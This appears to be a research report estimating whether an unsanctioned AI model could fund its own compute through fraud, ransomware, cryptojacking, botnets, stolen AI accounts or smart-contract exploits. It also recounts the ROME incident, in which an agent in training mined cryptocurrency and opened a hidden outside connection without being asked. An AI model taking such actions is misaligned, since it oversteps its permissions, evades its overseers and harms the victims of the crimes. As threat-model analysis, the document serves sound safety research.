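Ransomware offers a recent test of their argument. Criminals known as access brokers sell entry to companies' networks. The average price fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the firm Darkweb IQ cited by Chainalysis. The median ransom in 2025 was $59,556. Multiplying that by the 28% of victims who paid gives about $16,700 per victim, 38 times the price of access. Chainalysis notes that total ransoms were nearly 58 times brokers' receipts and suggests a "substantial return on investment".

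If spending $439 on access reliably brought in $16,700, however, brokers would charge more or carry out the extortion themselves. Most of the access on sale must be worth much less to a typical buyer. Darkweb IQ describes a glut of cheap access with limited uses, while verified access to large companies still sells for a high price. Brokers' receipts also understate attackers' costs, because many attackers break in without a broker. The ransom has to cover skill, labour and failed attempts as well as the price of access.

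Much of that labour is dull. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) studies the people who maintain the services that other criminals rent. A summary with the same title on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2020) describes their work as tedious and poorly paid, and KrebsOnSecurity (2020) compares it to a boring office job, not very different from ordinary system administration. A model might suit this work because boredom would not make it quit, but the low pay would still be a problem, and pay would probably fall further if many models could do the same work.

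The public sees cybercrime as more glamorous than it is, partly because victims prefer that picture. Collier and Clayton (2022) observed in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that people describe almost every incident as sophisticated, including very ordinary ones. If much of the work takes little skill, both a model and its competitors could enter the business easily.

### Why loss figures can mislead

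Estimates of total losses used to depend mainly on surveys, whose weakness Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explained with a simple formula:

estimated loss = (population ÷ number of respondents) × sum of reported losses

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people about their losses and scales the answers up to a population of 200 million. Every reported dollar then adds $200,000 to the estimate, so one person who invents a loss of $25,000 adds $5 billion. Errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss. Florêncio and Herley found that in most of the surveys they examined, one or two answers made up more than half of the estimated total.

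The FBI's total is safer because it sums reported losses without scaling them up, so an invented loss of $25,000 adds only $25,000. Very large claims can still raise the total substantially. Oregon's 2,175 complaints involving cryptocurrency totaled $546 million in losses, an average of $251,000, which is four times the national average of $62,600. The most likely explanation is a few enormous claims. At the national average, Oregon's total would have been about $410 million lower.

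Ransomware figures have the same problem. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that a few large payments skewed the average ransom in the second quarter of 2026. Medians are less affected by large payments, but they differ between sources. Chainalysis' median payment more than quadrupled in 2025, from $12,738 to $59,556, while the survey behind Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that median demands and payments had both fallen. The two sources cover different periods and victims, so both could be right, but a forecast based on $59,556 could easily be several times too high.

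### A small share of a very large market

The simplest argument that a model could pay for its compute through crime is based on the size of the market. A B200 node costs $486,000 to $667,000 a year. Reported losses are $20.9 billion, or 31,000 to 43,000 times as much, so a model that took one dollar in every 31,000 would match the cost of a node. Taking 0.1% of those losses would match the cost of 31 to 43 nodes, and taking 1% would match the cost of more than 300.

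The arithmetic is correct, and the deductions for laundering and partners don't change it much. In the middle case a criminal keeps 37% of the reported loss, so a 0.1% share would still pay for 11 to 15 nodes. The weak step is assuming that a newcomer could get any particular share. Many restaurants close even though each needs only a minute share of what a country spends on eating out.

A few large operations take much of the money. Burns Koven reports that scams without a visible link to sellers of AI tools received $719,000 each on average, but that their median daily revenue was only $518. A scam with that daily income would need almost four years to reach the average. Some scams may last that long, but it is more likely that a few very large ones pull the average up. The FBI says that one network it broke up in November 2025 had taken about $40 million from more than 500 Americans. In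 the middle case, that would leave $14.8 million, enough for 22 to 30 nodes for a year, though the network also had people to pay.

Ransomware looks less concentrated, which helps the market-share argument. Chainalysis cites counts of up to 85 active groups, so the average group received about $9.6 million in 2025. The ten kinds of ransomware that victims most often reported to the FBI accounted for half of the reported losses. If the ten largest groups also took half of all ransoms, the other 75 would have received $5.5 million each on average, enough for eight to eleven nodes before deductions. Some of those 75 surely earned far less, and the count leaves out anyone who failed before becoming known as a group.

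A newcomer to ransomware would mostly be taking money from existing gangs, while investment fraud is a growing market. Ransomware attackers claimed 50% more victims in 2025 but received 8% less money, so their income per claimed victim fell by 39%. (Some of the claims were false or repeated.) In investment fraud, complaints rose 52%. The average loss fell by 14%, but total losses still rose by 32%, or about $2 billion.

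Collecting the money is harder than the totals suggest. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) followed spam sales through to payment and found that a handful of banks handled 95% of the purchases it traced. Thousands of websites therefore depended on a few banks that could refuse to serve them. Business email fraud still relies on banks, since only 3% of its reported losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency.

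Investment fraud depends much less on banks, since 84% of its losses involve cryptocurrency, but it needs launderers instead. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language networks processed $16.1 billion in illicit funds in 2025 through nearly 1,800 wallets. The average of about $9 million per wallet suggests an industry organised around large customers. Burns Koven found that when US sanctions cut off one major marketplace for such services, its sellers moved elsewhere with little interruption. A model that could pay for computing directly in cryptocurrency might need less laundering than a person who wants to buy a house, and its costs would then be closer to the good case.

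Victims and police can also stop a fraud before the scammers collect all the money they hoped for. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who had sent money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78% of them had not known they were being cheated. The bureau estimates the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each.

### Whether cheaper labour makes more frauds profitable

Studies of past earnings may underestimate what a model could earn, because human criminals had to pay for labour. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* makes this case for investment and romance scams. Trained staff had to talk to each victim for weeks in the victim's own language, so the size of the staff limited the number of victims, but AI can now hold those conversations cheaply.

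The effect on profit is easy to see in a formula:

profit per person approached = chance of payment × net payment − cost of the approach

Suppose a criminal contacts 200 people, one of them pays, and the criminal keeps $4,000. The expected income is $20 per person contacted. If contacting each person costs $50 in staff time, the fraud loses $30 per person, so nobody runs it. If a model can do the same work for $5, the fraud makes $15 per person. These figures are invented, but they show why a fraud that has been unprofitable in the past could still be profitable for a model.

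Some evidence suggests that labour limits what scammers take. Burns Koven describes a notable drop in payments to long-running investment scams during the week of the Chinese New Year holiday, when many of the people who run them are presumably off work. But much of this labour is already cheap because it is forced. The FBI says that organised groups in Southeast Asia run these scams largely with victims of human trafficking. A model's advantage over a gang that pays no wages is smaller than the formula suggests, although the gang still has to house and guard its captives.

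Chainalysis measured AI's effect on scams by looking for payments from scammers to Chinese-language sellers of face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models, and comparing the scams that made such payments with the rest.

| Measure | Link to AI sellers | No visible link |
|---|---|---|
| Average received per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 |
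| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

On a typical day, the scams with a link earned about nine times as much and received about nine times as many payments. This could be because AI lets the same staff deal with more victims. A simpler explanation is that large, successful gangs buy more of everything, including AI. Burns Koven's other figures make this second explanation hard to dismiss. By the same kind of comparison, scams that bought ready-made phishing software were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as ordinary scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. Such purchases can hardly have multiplied a small scam's income hundreds of times, so the scams that made them must mostly have been big already.

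The comparison could also understate AI's effect, because the second column would include scammers who used free AI tools or paid for them by other means.

For 2025, the FBI separately recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. The average loss was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of that difference comes from the kinds of crime involved, since investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Within a single kind of crime, the differences are smaller, and the AI-related average is higher for some crimes and lower for others.

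| Crime | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Extortion, excluding ransomware | 1,764 | $1,700 | $1,400 |

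These averages give little support to the idea that AI persuades victims to hand over much more money. The labour argument could be right even so, because it depends only on there being more victims per criminal. The FBI doesn't measure this, and victims who never realised that AI was involved would not have mentioned it. The business email figure is also based on only 135 complaints, so one or two large thefts could account for it.

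If AI makes fraud cheaper, it does so for every fraudster. Burns Koven expects virtually all scams to use AI before long. In the invented example, suppose that cheaper approaches lead criminals to make ten times as many, while victims' total losses stay the same. Income per approach would then fall from $20 to $2, and even a model that spends only $5 per approach would lose money. Losses have been growing, so the fall would probably be less severe. But Darkweb IQ already names AI-assisted tools as one reason the price of access to company networks has collapsed. The largest profits should go to whoever uses a cheaper method before others do. Human gangs can buy the same AI, and they don't have to escape from anywhere to use it.

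### What the income would pay for

Applying the three net shares to Chainalysis' figures gives a range of daily incomes. The ransomware rows assume one payment a month, equal to the median payment in either 2025 or 2024. All amounts are before subtracting the cost of inference.

| Source of income | Received per day | Net, poor case | Net, middle case | Net, good case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median scam, no visible AI link | $518 | $32 | $240 | $409 |
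| Median scam, linked to AI sellers | $4,838 | $300 | $2,240 | $3,820 |
| One ransom a month, 2025 median | $1,958 | $121 | $906 | $1,550 |
| One ransom a month, 2024 median | $419 | $26 | $194 | $331 |

The median scam without an AI link would not cover the rent of a B200 node, at $1,330 to $1,830 a day, even in the good case. The median AI-linked scam would cover it in the middle case, with $410 to $910 a day left over, but not in the poor case. One ransom a month at the 2025 median would cover the rent only in the good case, and only at the lower end of the price range. In the middle case, a model would need 18 to 24 such ransoms a year, which would mean attacking roughly 63 to 86 organisations if 28% of victims paid.

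An agent that buys tokens for an open-weight model could cover its costs with much less fraud income than a stolen model running on its own hardware would need. A copy working around the clock costs about $210 a day. In the middle case, the median scam without an AI link would bring in about $30 a day more than that. At Sami's cost of $30 a day, even the poor case would just break even.

The scam figures leave out operations that earned nothing, because Chainalysis can only measure a scam that has received money. No source counts these failures, but if there were three for every operation in the data, the middle case for AI-linked scams would fall from $2,240 to $560 a day, less than half the rent of a node. The figures could also understate what an operation earns, since one gang may run several scams that Chainalysis counts separately.

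The model would also have to pay for compute before the fraud brought in any money. If the first income took six weeks to arrive, a self-hosted model would have spent $56,000 to $77,000 on rent by then, while an agent buying tokens around the clock would have spent about $8,800. A model with no savings would have to get that money from another source.

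## Could it mine cryptocurrency or run on machines it does not pay for?

A model could mine cryptocurrency without having to persuade customers or victims to pay it. The miner's computer does calculations that help secure a shared record of payments, and the network pays new coins straight into a digital wallet. A model that already has GPUs could therefore start earning within hours, but it would earn very little.

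### What a rented GPU earns

GPU miners lost their largest source of income in September 2022, when the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped using mining. A new coin called Pearl revived the business in April 2026. Mining Pearl involves multiplying large grids of numbers, which is also most of what a GPU does when it runs an AI model, so the best chips for AI are also good at mining Pearl.

The network shares out new coins roughly in proportion to each miner's speed:

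income per day = (GPU's speed ÷ network's speed) × coins issued per day × coin price

Kryptex's *NVIDIA DGX B200 GPU*, a page from a company that makes mining software, lists a B200's mining speed as 775 terahashes a second (TH/s). MiningBoard's *PearlHash*, a page that tracks mining income, puts the whole network at 83.66 million TH/s in mid-November 2026. The block rewards and times on the same page imply that the network issued about 969,000 coins a day, and each coin was priced at $1.54. A B200 would therefore have mined about nine coins a day, worth $13.80.

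The table compares that income with rent. Rents for the RTX 5090, a gaming card, come from the listings in MiningBoard's *Nvidia RTX 5090*. For the H100 and the RTX 5090, mining income is MiningBoard's profit figure with the cost of electricity added back, because rent normally includes electricity.

| GPU | Mining income per day | Rent per day | Share of rent covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $13.80 | $167 to $228 | 6% to 8% |
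| H200 | $12.60 | $111 to $165 | 8% to 11% |
| H100 | About $10.40 | $71 to $74 | About 14% |
| RTX 5090 | About $5.10 | $9 to $17 | 31% to 57% |

A node of eight B200s would earn about $110 a day from mining Pearl and cost $1,330 to $1,830 a day to rent. For mining to cover the rent, Pearl's price would have to rise 12- to 17-fold without attracting any new miners.

Pearl is also unusually profitable by recent standards. Kryptex's *NVIDIA H200* lists a profit of $792 for the year to August 2026, or about $2 a day, from mining whichever coin paid best. Adding back electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour brings the total to about $1,300, enough to rent the same chip for eight to twelve days.

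### Why owners leave so little for renters

The owner of a GPU can also mine with it. MiningBoard calculates that an H100's owner could make $8.77 a day by mining, after paying for electricity, or $38.45 by renting the chip out. For an RTX 5090, the figures are $3.94 and $10.70. If mining earned more than rent, owners would mine with their machines instead of renting them out, until rents rose or mining income fell.

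The marketplace's fee makes this worse for the renter. On Vast.ai, a large GPU marketplace, the owner keeps 85% of what the renter pays, according to MiningBoard's *GPU Mining vs AI Rental*. Suppose a card costs $10 a day to rent. The owner receives $8.50 and would do better to mine with the card if mining brought in more than that. A renter who mines can therefore expect to lose at least $1.50 a day, unless the owner is slow to react or has already signed a long contract.

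Many GPUs earn more from mining than from rental. Of the 293 GPU models that MiningBoard tracks, only 105 earn more from rental. But the others are mainly older Nvidia cards, AMD cards and cards with very little memory. Few AI customers want them, and their owners know that mining is the best use for them.

A model might also hope that its coins will rise in value. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) suggests that some people mine Pearl at a loss for this reason, since its price has swung sharply. But anyone who wants to bet on the coin can buy it directly. A self-hosted model would also have to sell most of its coins immediately to pay the next day's rent.

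### The exception in May 2026

For a few weeks, people made a profit by renting gaming GPUs on marketplaces and using them to mine the cryptocurrency Pearl. Its network opened on 27 April, and in mid-May the AI hosting company Together AI announced a partnership with Pearl's developers. The coin's price rose from $0.30 on 22 May to a peak of about $1.70 on 28 May, then fell to $0.61 by the end of the month.

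Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) reported that estimated mining income from an RTX 5090 had fallen from $33.80 to $17.19 a day by 31 May. Basu found 64 of these cards on Vast.ai that day, at a median rent of $1.20 an hour, or $28.80 a day. A renter paying the median would have made $5 a day at the earlier income and lost about $11.60 a day at the later one. The cheapest card cost 30 cents an hour and would have been profitable at either income.

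At the best moment, an agent renting RTX 5090s for 30 cents an hour each would have made $26.60 a day per card. It would have needed 50 to 69 cards at that price to pay for a B200 node at November rents, which was roughly every RTX 5090 on the marketplace. But two cards would have covered the $30 a day that Sami, the freelancing agent, spent on inference.

The profit margin disappeared because miners' costs rose while their earnings fell. Rents for the cheaper GPUs on Vast.ai rose 38% in two weeks, and the share of those machines in use rose from 57% to 94%. Rents for data-centre GPUs, which few people used for mining, rose 15% over the same period, so Basu attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl. Each new miner also reduced everyone else's share of the coins, and Philpot (2026), in *Pearl (PRL)*, writes that the trade works only briefly "because everyone runs the same trade".

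The coin's price later doubled, from $0.76 in early June to $1.54 in mid-November, but the profits didn't return. Over the same months, the network's total mining speed grew about 3.5-fold and the number of coins issued each day fell by more than half, so income per unit of mining speed dropped by almost three quarters.

Basu also tried mining on rented RTX 3090s. Over about eight hours, they cost $5.70 and earned 1.2477 coins, worth 95 cents at the June price, a loss of $4.75 (Basu reports $5.44, which doesn't fit that price). Basu calculated that this card should almost break even. One possible reason it didn't is that the mining pool, a group of miners who share rewards, based its payments on recent work, which would delay a newcomer's income.

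### Mining while the model runs

Pearl's developers say that the multiplications a GPU performs for inference can also count as mining, so one run of the chip produces both text and coins. If this works in practice, a self-hosted model could mine coins simply by running. Together AI has sold the output of one open-weight model on this basis at more than 25% below its usual price, with the future value of the coins making up the difference.

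Basu estimates that mining while running a model would reduce mining speed by 10% to 30%. A B200 node would then earn $77 to $100 a day in coins while it ran the model, or 4% to 7% of its rent. These figures are probably too high, because mining keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy all the time, whereas a model serving a few agents spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. When the model had no work, it could also earn at most about $110 a day by mining.

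Hardly anyone seems to combine mining with inference. The network accepts random numbers as well as numbers from a real model, and Basu found no sign of inference in the most widely used mining program. A model would lose nothing by trying to combine the two, but it would still have to earn more than nine tenths of its rent from other sources.

### Cryptojacking

Cryptojacking, or mining on other people's machines without permission, is appealing because the miner has no rent to cover. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) measured how much it earns. The study analysed about 4.5 million malicious programs from 2007 to 2019, of which 1.2 million were miners, and extracted the wallets and mining pools they used. Many pools publish what they pay to each wallet, so the study could add up the payments. It also grouped related programs into campaigns.

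Nearly all of the money was in Monero, a coin that hides who pays whom and that ordinary processors can mine. Criminals had mined about 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation, worth about $58 million, although the true value depends on when they sold it. Over the five years after Monero began in 2014, that averages about $12 million a year, enough to rent 17 to 24 B200 nodes at late-2026 prices. That money was split among all the criminals mining Monero, and some campaigns took several million dollars each, which left much less for the others.

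Browser mining, in which a web page uses a visitor's processor while the page is open, earned less. *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2018) matched blocks in Monero's public record to Coinhive, the largest such service, and found that it had mined 1.18% of them. This earned 1,293 coins in June 2018, then worth roughly $150,000, or $5,000 a day for Coinhive and all its users together. Ten users dominated its link-forwarding service, which made people mine before it sent them on to another page. When Coinhive closed in March 2019, its users lost that income, including any who had never been caught.

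Cloud servers are faster than home computers, but customers pay for them by the hour, so the victim's bill can be very large. The security company Sysdig reported in its *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* that a group called TeamTNT had mined about $8,100 in cryptocurrency at a cost to its victims of more than $430,000. US prosecutors in Brooklyn charged a Nebraska man with defrauding two cloud providers of $3.5 million of computing and using it to mine about $970,000 in cryptocurrency in 2021. In August 2025, a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

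| Case | Cost of the computing | Income from mining | Cost per dollar mined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeamTNT, 2022 report | $430,000 | $8,100 | $53 |
| Fraud against cloud providers, 2021 | $3.5 million | $970,000 | $3.60 |
| One B200 node for a day, November 2026 | $1,330 to $1,830 | $110 | $12 to $17 |

The 2021 fraud was much more efficient partly because its operator could still mine Ethereum, and did so during a price boom. At the 2026 ratio, mining with the same $3.5 million of computing would yield only about $210,000 to $290,000. The same computing could instead keep a B200 node running inference for five to seven years.

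A stolen GPU is worth more to an unsanctioned model than to a human thief. The thief has little use for GPU time and has to turn it into money, even at a terrible rate, while the model needs the time to run. The model would have to mine on 96 to 132 hijacked B200s to pay the rent on one node, but it could run directly on eight.

### The economics of a botnet

Hijacked data-centre GPUs are rare, and most infected machines are ordinary computers. In *Ransom Where?* (January 2018), Cisco's security group Talos estimated that an average infected computer could mine 25 cents' worth of Monero a day, so a botnet of 2,000 would make $500 a day. That estimate is probably high because Monero's price was near the top of a boom. The right-hand column below assumes five cents a day instead.

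| Daily cost to cover | Computers needed at 25 cents | Computers needed at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $30 (Sami's inference) | 120 | 600 |
| $210 (one copy buying tokens around the clock) | 840 | 4,200 |
| $1,330 to $1,830 (a B200 node) | 5,300 to 7,300 | 26,600 to 36,600 |

Infected computers are cheap. Caballero, Grier and colleagues investigated the trade in *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011) and found prices of $100 to $180 per thousand machines in the United States and Britain, and as little as $7 or $8 in less popular regions, mostly in Asia. The profit from each one depends on how long it keeps mining:

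profit per machine per day = daily income − (purchase price ÷ days it lasts)

A computer bought for 18 cents that earned five cents a day would pay for itself in under four days. If it lasted thirty days, the purchase price would average 0.6 cents a day, leaving a profit of 4.4 cents. At that rate, a botnet of 840 such computers would make about $37 a day, a little more than Sami spent.

The margin is only a rough guide because the prices and incomes come from different years. It also looks too high, like the margin on cheap access to company networks. Some machines are presumably too slow or already infected by competitors, and others mine for only a few days before the owner or a security program removes the miner.

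Large botnets also risk losing their income, because mining pools ban wallets that appear to belong to botnets. Users of the criminal forums that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil read regarded about 2,000 machines as a sensible limit. At five cents a day each, 2,000 machines earn $100 a day. Monero's developers also changed its mining calculations from time to time, and malware stopped earning unless its owner updated it, which Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found only some criminals did.

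Most people earned little because the processors don't produce much of value. Technical skill wasn't the obstacle, since beginners could already buy a mining program for $35 on average. A model might be more diligent, but the processors' low output would still limit its income.

### Could a botnet run the model itself?

If each computer in a botnet of 2,000 has 8 GB of memory to spare, together they have 16,000 GB, 20 times the 800 GB that DeepSeek V4-Pro needs for its weights. But running the model on them is difficult because the memory is split across 2,000 separate machines.

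Running V4-Pro this way would take at least 100 of the computers, each holding one slice of the model. To produce a token, the first computer would do its part of the calculation and send the result to the second, and so on. If each transfer over home internet connections took 50 milliseconds, the transfers alone would take five seconds per token. An average agent step, with about 800 tokens of output, would take 67 minutes. A rented node working at 75 tokens a second would produce the same output in 11 seconds.

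The chain could work on many texts at once, so it might support many very slow agents, but it would keep breaking. If each computer had a 99% chance of staying online for the next hour, the chance that all 100 would stay online is only 37%. The model would need spare copies of every slice, and a replacement computer with a 100-megabit connection would take about 11 minutes to download its 8 GB slice.

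Volunteers with better hardware have run a large model over the internet. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ran a 176-billion-parameter model on consumer GPUs in different places, at about one token a second. At that speed, an agent step would take 13 minutes. But those volunteers wanted the system to work, while the owners of hijacked machines turn them off, use them for other things and remove programs that slow them down.

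Few machines could hold a large model without such a chain, even among those whose owners deliberately mine with GPUs. Basu classified 8,012 machines in one Pearl mining pool by their speed. Only 40 (0.5%) were in the class of the H200 and B200, and another 249 were in the class of the H100. About a third were in the class of the RTX 3090, which can hold a 30-billion-parameter model. A botnet of office and home computers would contain fewer machines in each of these classes.

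A single hijacked B200 node would solve the problem. At five cents per computer, it would be worth more to the model than a botnet of 26,000 computers. But eight B200s bring their owner about $1,200 a day in rental income, by MiningBoard's figures, and nearly any business would notice if that income stopped.

### Stolen AI accounts

An agent that can use somebody else's AI account doesn't need GPUs at all. Sysdig named this kind of theft in its 2024 article *LLMjacking*, after finding attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach AI models. It calculated that an attacker who used everything the account allowed could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day, enough to rent 25 to 35 B200 nodes at November prices.

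Thieves resell such access for a tiny fraction of its cost. *LLMjacking Targets DeepSeek* (Sysdig, 2025) describes servers that pass customers' requests to models through stolen accounts, with access sold for about $30 a month. One server used nearly $50,000 of inference at list prices in four and a half days, or about $11,000 a day. Even a hundred customers paying $30 a month would bring the seller only $100 a day, so the victims would lose about $110 for every dollar the seller took in.

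An unsanctioned model could exploit that waste. Access at $30 a month costs $1 a day, and Sami's income of 63 cents a day would cover almost two thirds of it. Another 25 cents a day from freelancing, plus the occasional odd job, might close the gap, so even an agent that earns very little could roughly break even with stolen access.

An agent that worked all day probably couldn't keep getting this price. The price is based on customers who use a chatbot for an hour or two, and sellers would have to charge more or cut customers off if each one used 420 million tokens a day. A newcomer would also risk being cheated, as in other criminal markets.

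Access also tends to end quickly because it is so expensive for the victim. A company may overlook an extra $30 a day for months, but an extra $11,000 a day should set off a billing alert or exhaust the account's limit. The server in Sysdig's example had been up for four and a half days when the researchers found it, so it may have lasted longer. An agent relying on stolen accounts would need a steady supply of new ones and would stop working whenever they ran out. A stolen closed model could not run this way at all, because it has to host itself.

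Some people leave models open to the public by accident. In January 2026 the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that were running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models, and that anyone on the internet could reach. An agent would pay nothing to use one. But Ollama is popular with people who run small models on their own computers, so few of these machines are likely to hold anything close to V4-Pro. An owner can also end the access by turning the computer off.

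### ROME, the agent that mined during training

One AI agent, ROME, is known to have mined cryptocurrency without being asked. A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training it to carry out long tasks on a computer. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes a training system in which one program sets the agent tasks and another runs it inside sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep its actions from reaching other machines.

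During training, the agent tried to use the team's GPUs for mining and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The activity set off Alibaba's internal security alarms. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the researchers found that no prompt had asked for mining or the connection. They tightened the restrictions on the agent and changed its training to discourage such behaviour.

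ROME is good evidence that a model can turn to mining on its own, but much weaker evidence that it could support itself that way. Axios does not report any income from the episode, and prices at the time suggest that it would have been small. In the year to August 2026, an H200 earned an average of about $3.60 a day before electricity, so a hundred would have earned about $360. Renting them would have cost at least $11,000 a day. Actual income in 2025 was probably even lower, because that average includes the Pearl rush.

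ROME also had no bills to pay, because Alibaba supplied the GPUs and electricity, as the victim does in any hijacking. The agent would have kept running without mining anything. Mining would have helped it only if it had kept the money and later spent it on computing elsewhere. A hundred GPUs earning a total of $360 a day would have had to mine undetected for about four days to pay for one day on a B200 node.

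## Could it profit from smart contracts, trading or a token of its own?

Mining pays badly because the calculations are worth little. But a flaw in a smart contract can be worth millions of dollars to whoever finds it.

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, the kind of shared public record that cryptocurrencies use, and it can hold money and pay it out by its own rules. A mistake in those rules can let a stranger withdraw other people's funds without having to satisfy a client or deceive a victim. In November 2025, for example, a thief used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service.

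### A scan of 2,849 new contracts

The best evidence on whether searching for such flaws is profitable comes from a late-2025 project by Anthropic and the research programme MATS. Xiao, Killian and colleagues first built SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent worked on a private copy of the blockchain as it stood before the theft. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

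That total is almost no guide to profit, because the set contains only contracts with a proven flaw, and a real searcher also has to pay to examine sound ones. Some models' training data may also have included accounts of the thefts. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 thefts that happened after its training data ended, taking $3.7 million.

Xiao and colleagues then tried contracts with no known flaw. They started with 9.4 million contracts that had appeared on the Binance Smart Chain blockchain over six months. They kept the 2,849 that handled a common type of token, had traded recently, had public code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each contract once, again in simulation. It found two flaws worth $3,694 in total, and the inference cost $3,476. The profit of $218 would rent a B200 node for three to four hours.

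The expected value of a single scan is:

expected profit = chance of a find × chance of being first × value kept − inference − fees

| Term | Value in the scan |
|---|---|
| Chance of a find | 2 in 2,849, or 0.07% |
| Average value of a find | $1,847 |
| Expected income per scan | $1.30 |
| Inference per scan | $1.22 |
| Expected profit per scan | $0.08 |

The eight cents is the agent's profit if it always acts before its competitors, keeps everything and pays no fees. If it falls short on any of these and loses 6% of the value, it makes no profit.

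Even with cheaper inference, scanning new contracts would have earned too little to support an agent, because there were too few of them. The two flaws found in six months of new contracts would have brought in an average of about $20 a day before any costs, while Sami, the freelancing agent, spent $30 a day on inference alone. One of the flaws would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held more money, raising the average to about $110 a day. An agent could also search other blockchains and older contracts.

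### How large a find has to be

In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) describe A1, a system that gives a model tools for reading a contract and testing an attack in simulation. They ran it with six models on 36 past thefts. At least one model succeeded in 26 of the cases, and the best attacks took a total of $9.33 million, including $8.59 million from a single contract.

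They also worked out when scanning would pay. Suppose a scan costs $3 and one contract in 1,000 has a flaw worth exploiting. An attacker and a defender both use A1, so each finds the flaw first half the time. The attacker's expected profit per scan is then:

0.1% × value of the flaw ÷ 2 − $3

An attacker breaks even when the flaw is worth $6,000. A defender reports the flaw for a reward, which Gervais and Zhou put at 10% of the money at risk, and so breaks even only at $60,000. They conclude that AI scanning could favour attackers, who can use the proceeds of one theft to pay for thousands more scans.

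The $6,000 figure is probably too low because the formula assumes that a scan never misses a flaw. OpenAI's o3-pro, the strongest model in the test, succeeded in 54.2% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59. If both sides used o3-pro and missed the same flaws, the attacker would need finds worth about $13,000.

The comparison also leaves out developers. A developer who scans a contract before releasing it does not have to compete with attackers and protects the whole sum, while a bounty hunter earns only a tenth of it. On the same assumptions, a $3 scan is worthwhile for any contract that will hold more than $3,000. Attackers therefore have an advantage over bounty hunters, but not over careful developers.

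Starting late also reduces profit. In Gervais and Zhou's simulation, o3-pro had a 46.5% chance of producing a working attack before the historical thief struck if it started at once, and a 21% chance if it started a week late. If one contract in 1,000 had a flaw, a 21% chance would bring in only $4.20 per scan on average, even with finds worth $20,000 each. That is less than o3-pro's average cost per scan plus the $3 of overhead that Gervais and Zhou add in this part of their analysis. These numbers rule out their claim that o3-pro would stay profitable at that flaw rate with a thirty-day delay. Elsewhere they write that it would take six flawed contracts in 1,000.

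### What rivals do to the odds

With more than two equally fast searchers, each one's chance of being first falls further. The table shows how much the average find must be worth for a searcher to break even. The last two columns use Gervais and Zhou's $3 per scan.

| Equally fast searchers | Costs and finds as in the 2,849-contract scan | One flaw in 1,000 contracts | One flaw in 10,000 contracts |
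|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,740 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $3,480 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 | $17,400 | $30,000 | $300,000 |

The scan's average find, at $1,847, would cover costs only for a searcher with no rivals. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 past thefts and found a much larger median profit of $49,000, enough to cover every case in the table except the two most difficult. But the collection contains only thefts that somebody noticed and recorded, so it probably leaves out many small ones.

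Other people acted within days on both flaws found in the scan of 2,849 contracts. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the first contract's funds, an anonymous volunteer recovered the money and returned it to its owners. An attacker used the second flaw four days after the agent found it and took about $1,000. An agent that acted immediately might have taken the money first in both cases, but others were evidently looking for such flaws too.

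Some of the competitors are groups with money, launderers and years of practice. Two thefts in April 2026 took almost $600 million. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that the attackers, probably groups linked to North Korea, appear to have used AI to choose targets and design the attacks.

Defenders can also reduce the value of an exploit after the theft has begun. When an attacker drained $2.23 million from the trading network Hydration, its operators paused the network and offered a 10% reward for the money's return, as White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*. Some of the loot may be impossible to sell even if no defender intervenes. Another attacker created about 10 quadrillion of a gaming project's tokens, but selling them brought in only about $1 million because the price collapsed, according to White's *Fusionist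 exploited for $1.87 million*.

Old contracts may be easier to exploit than new ones. Only 153 of the 541 in Huang and colleagues' collection were designed to let the owner replace faulty code, so developers can't simply repair the rest. Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026) reports that the security firm CertiK counted 73 thefts in the first half of 2026 that used code flaws in contracts at least a year old, compared with 45 in all of 2025. CertiK suspects that AI is helping attackers read far more code than before. The supply of old contracts is limited, though, and each theft reduces it.

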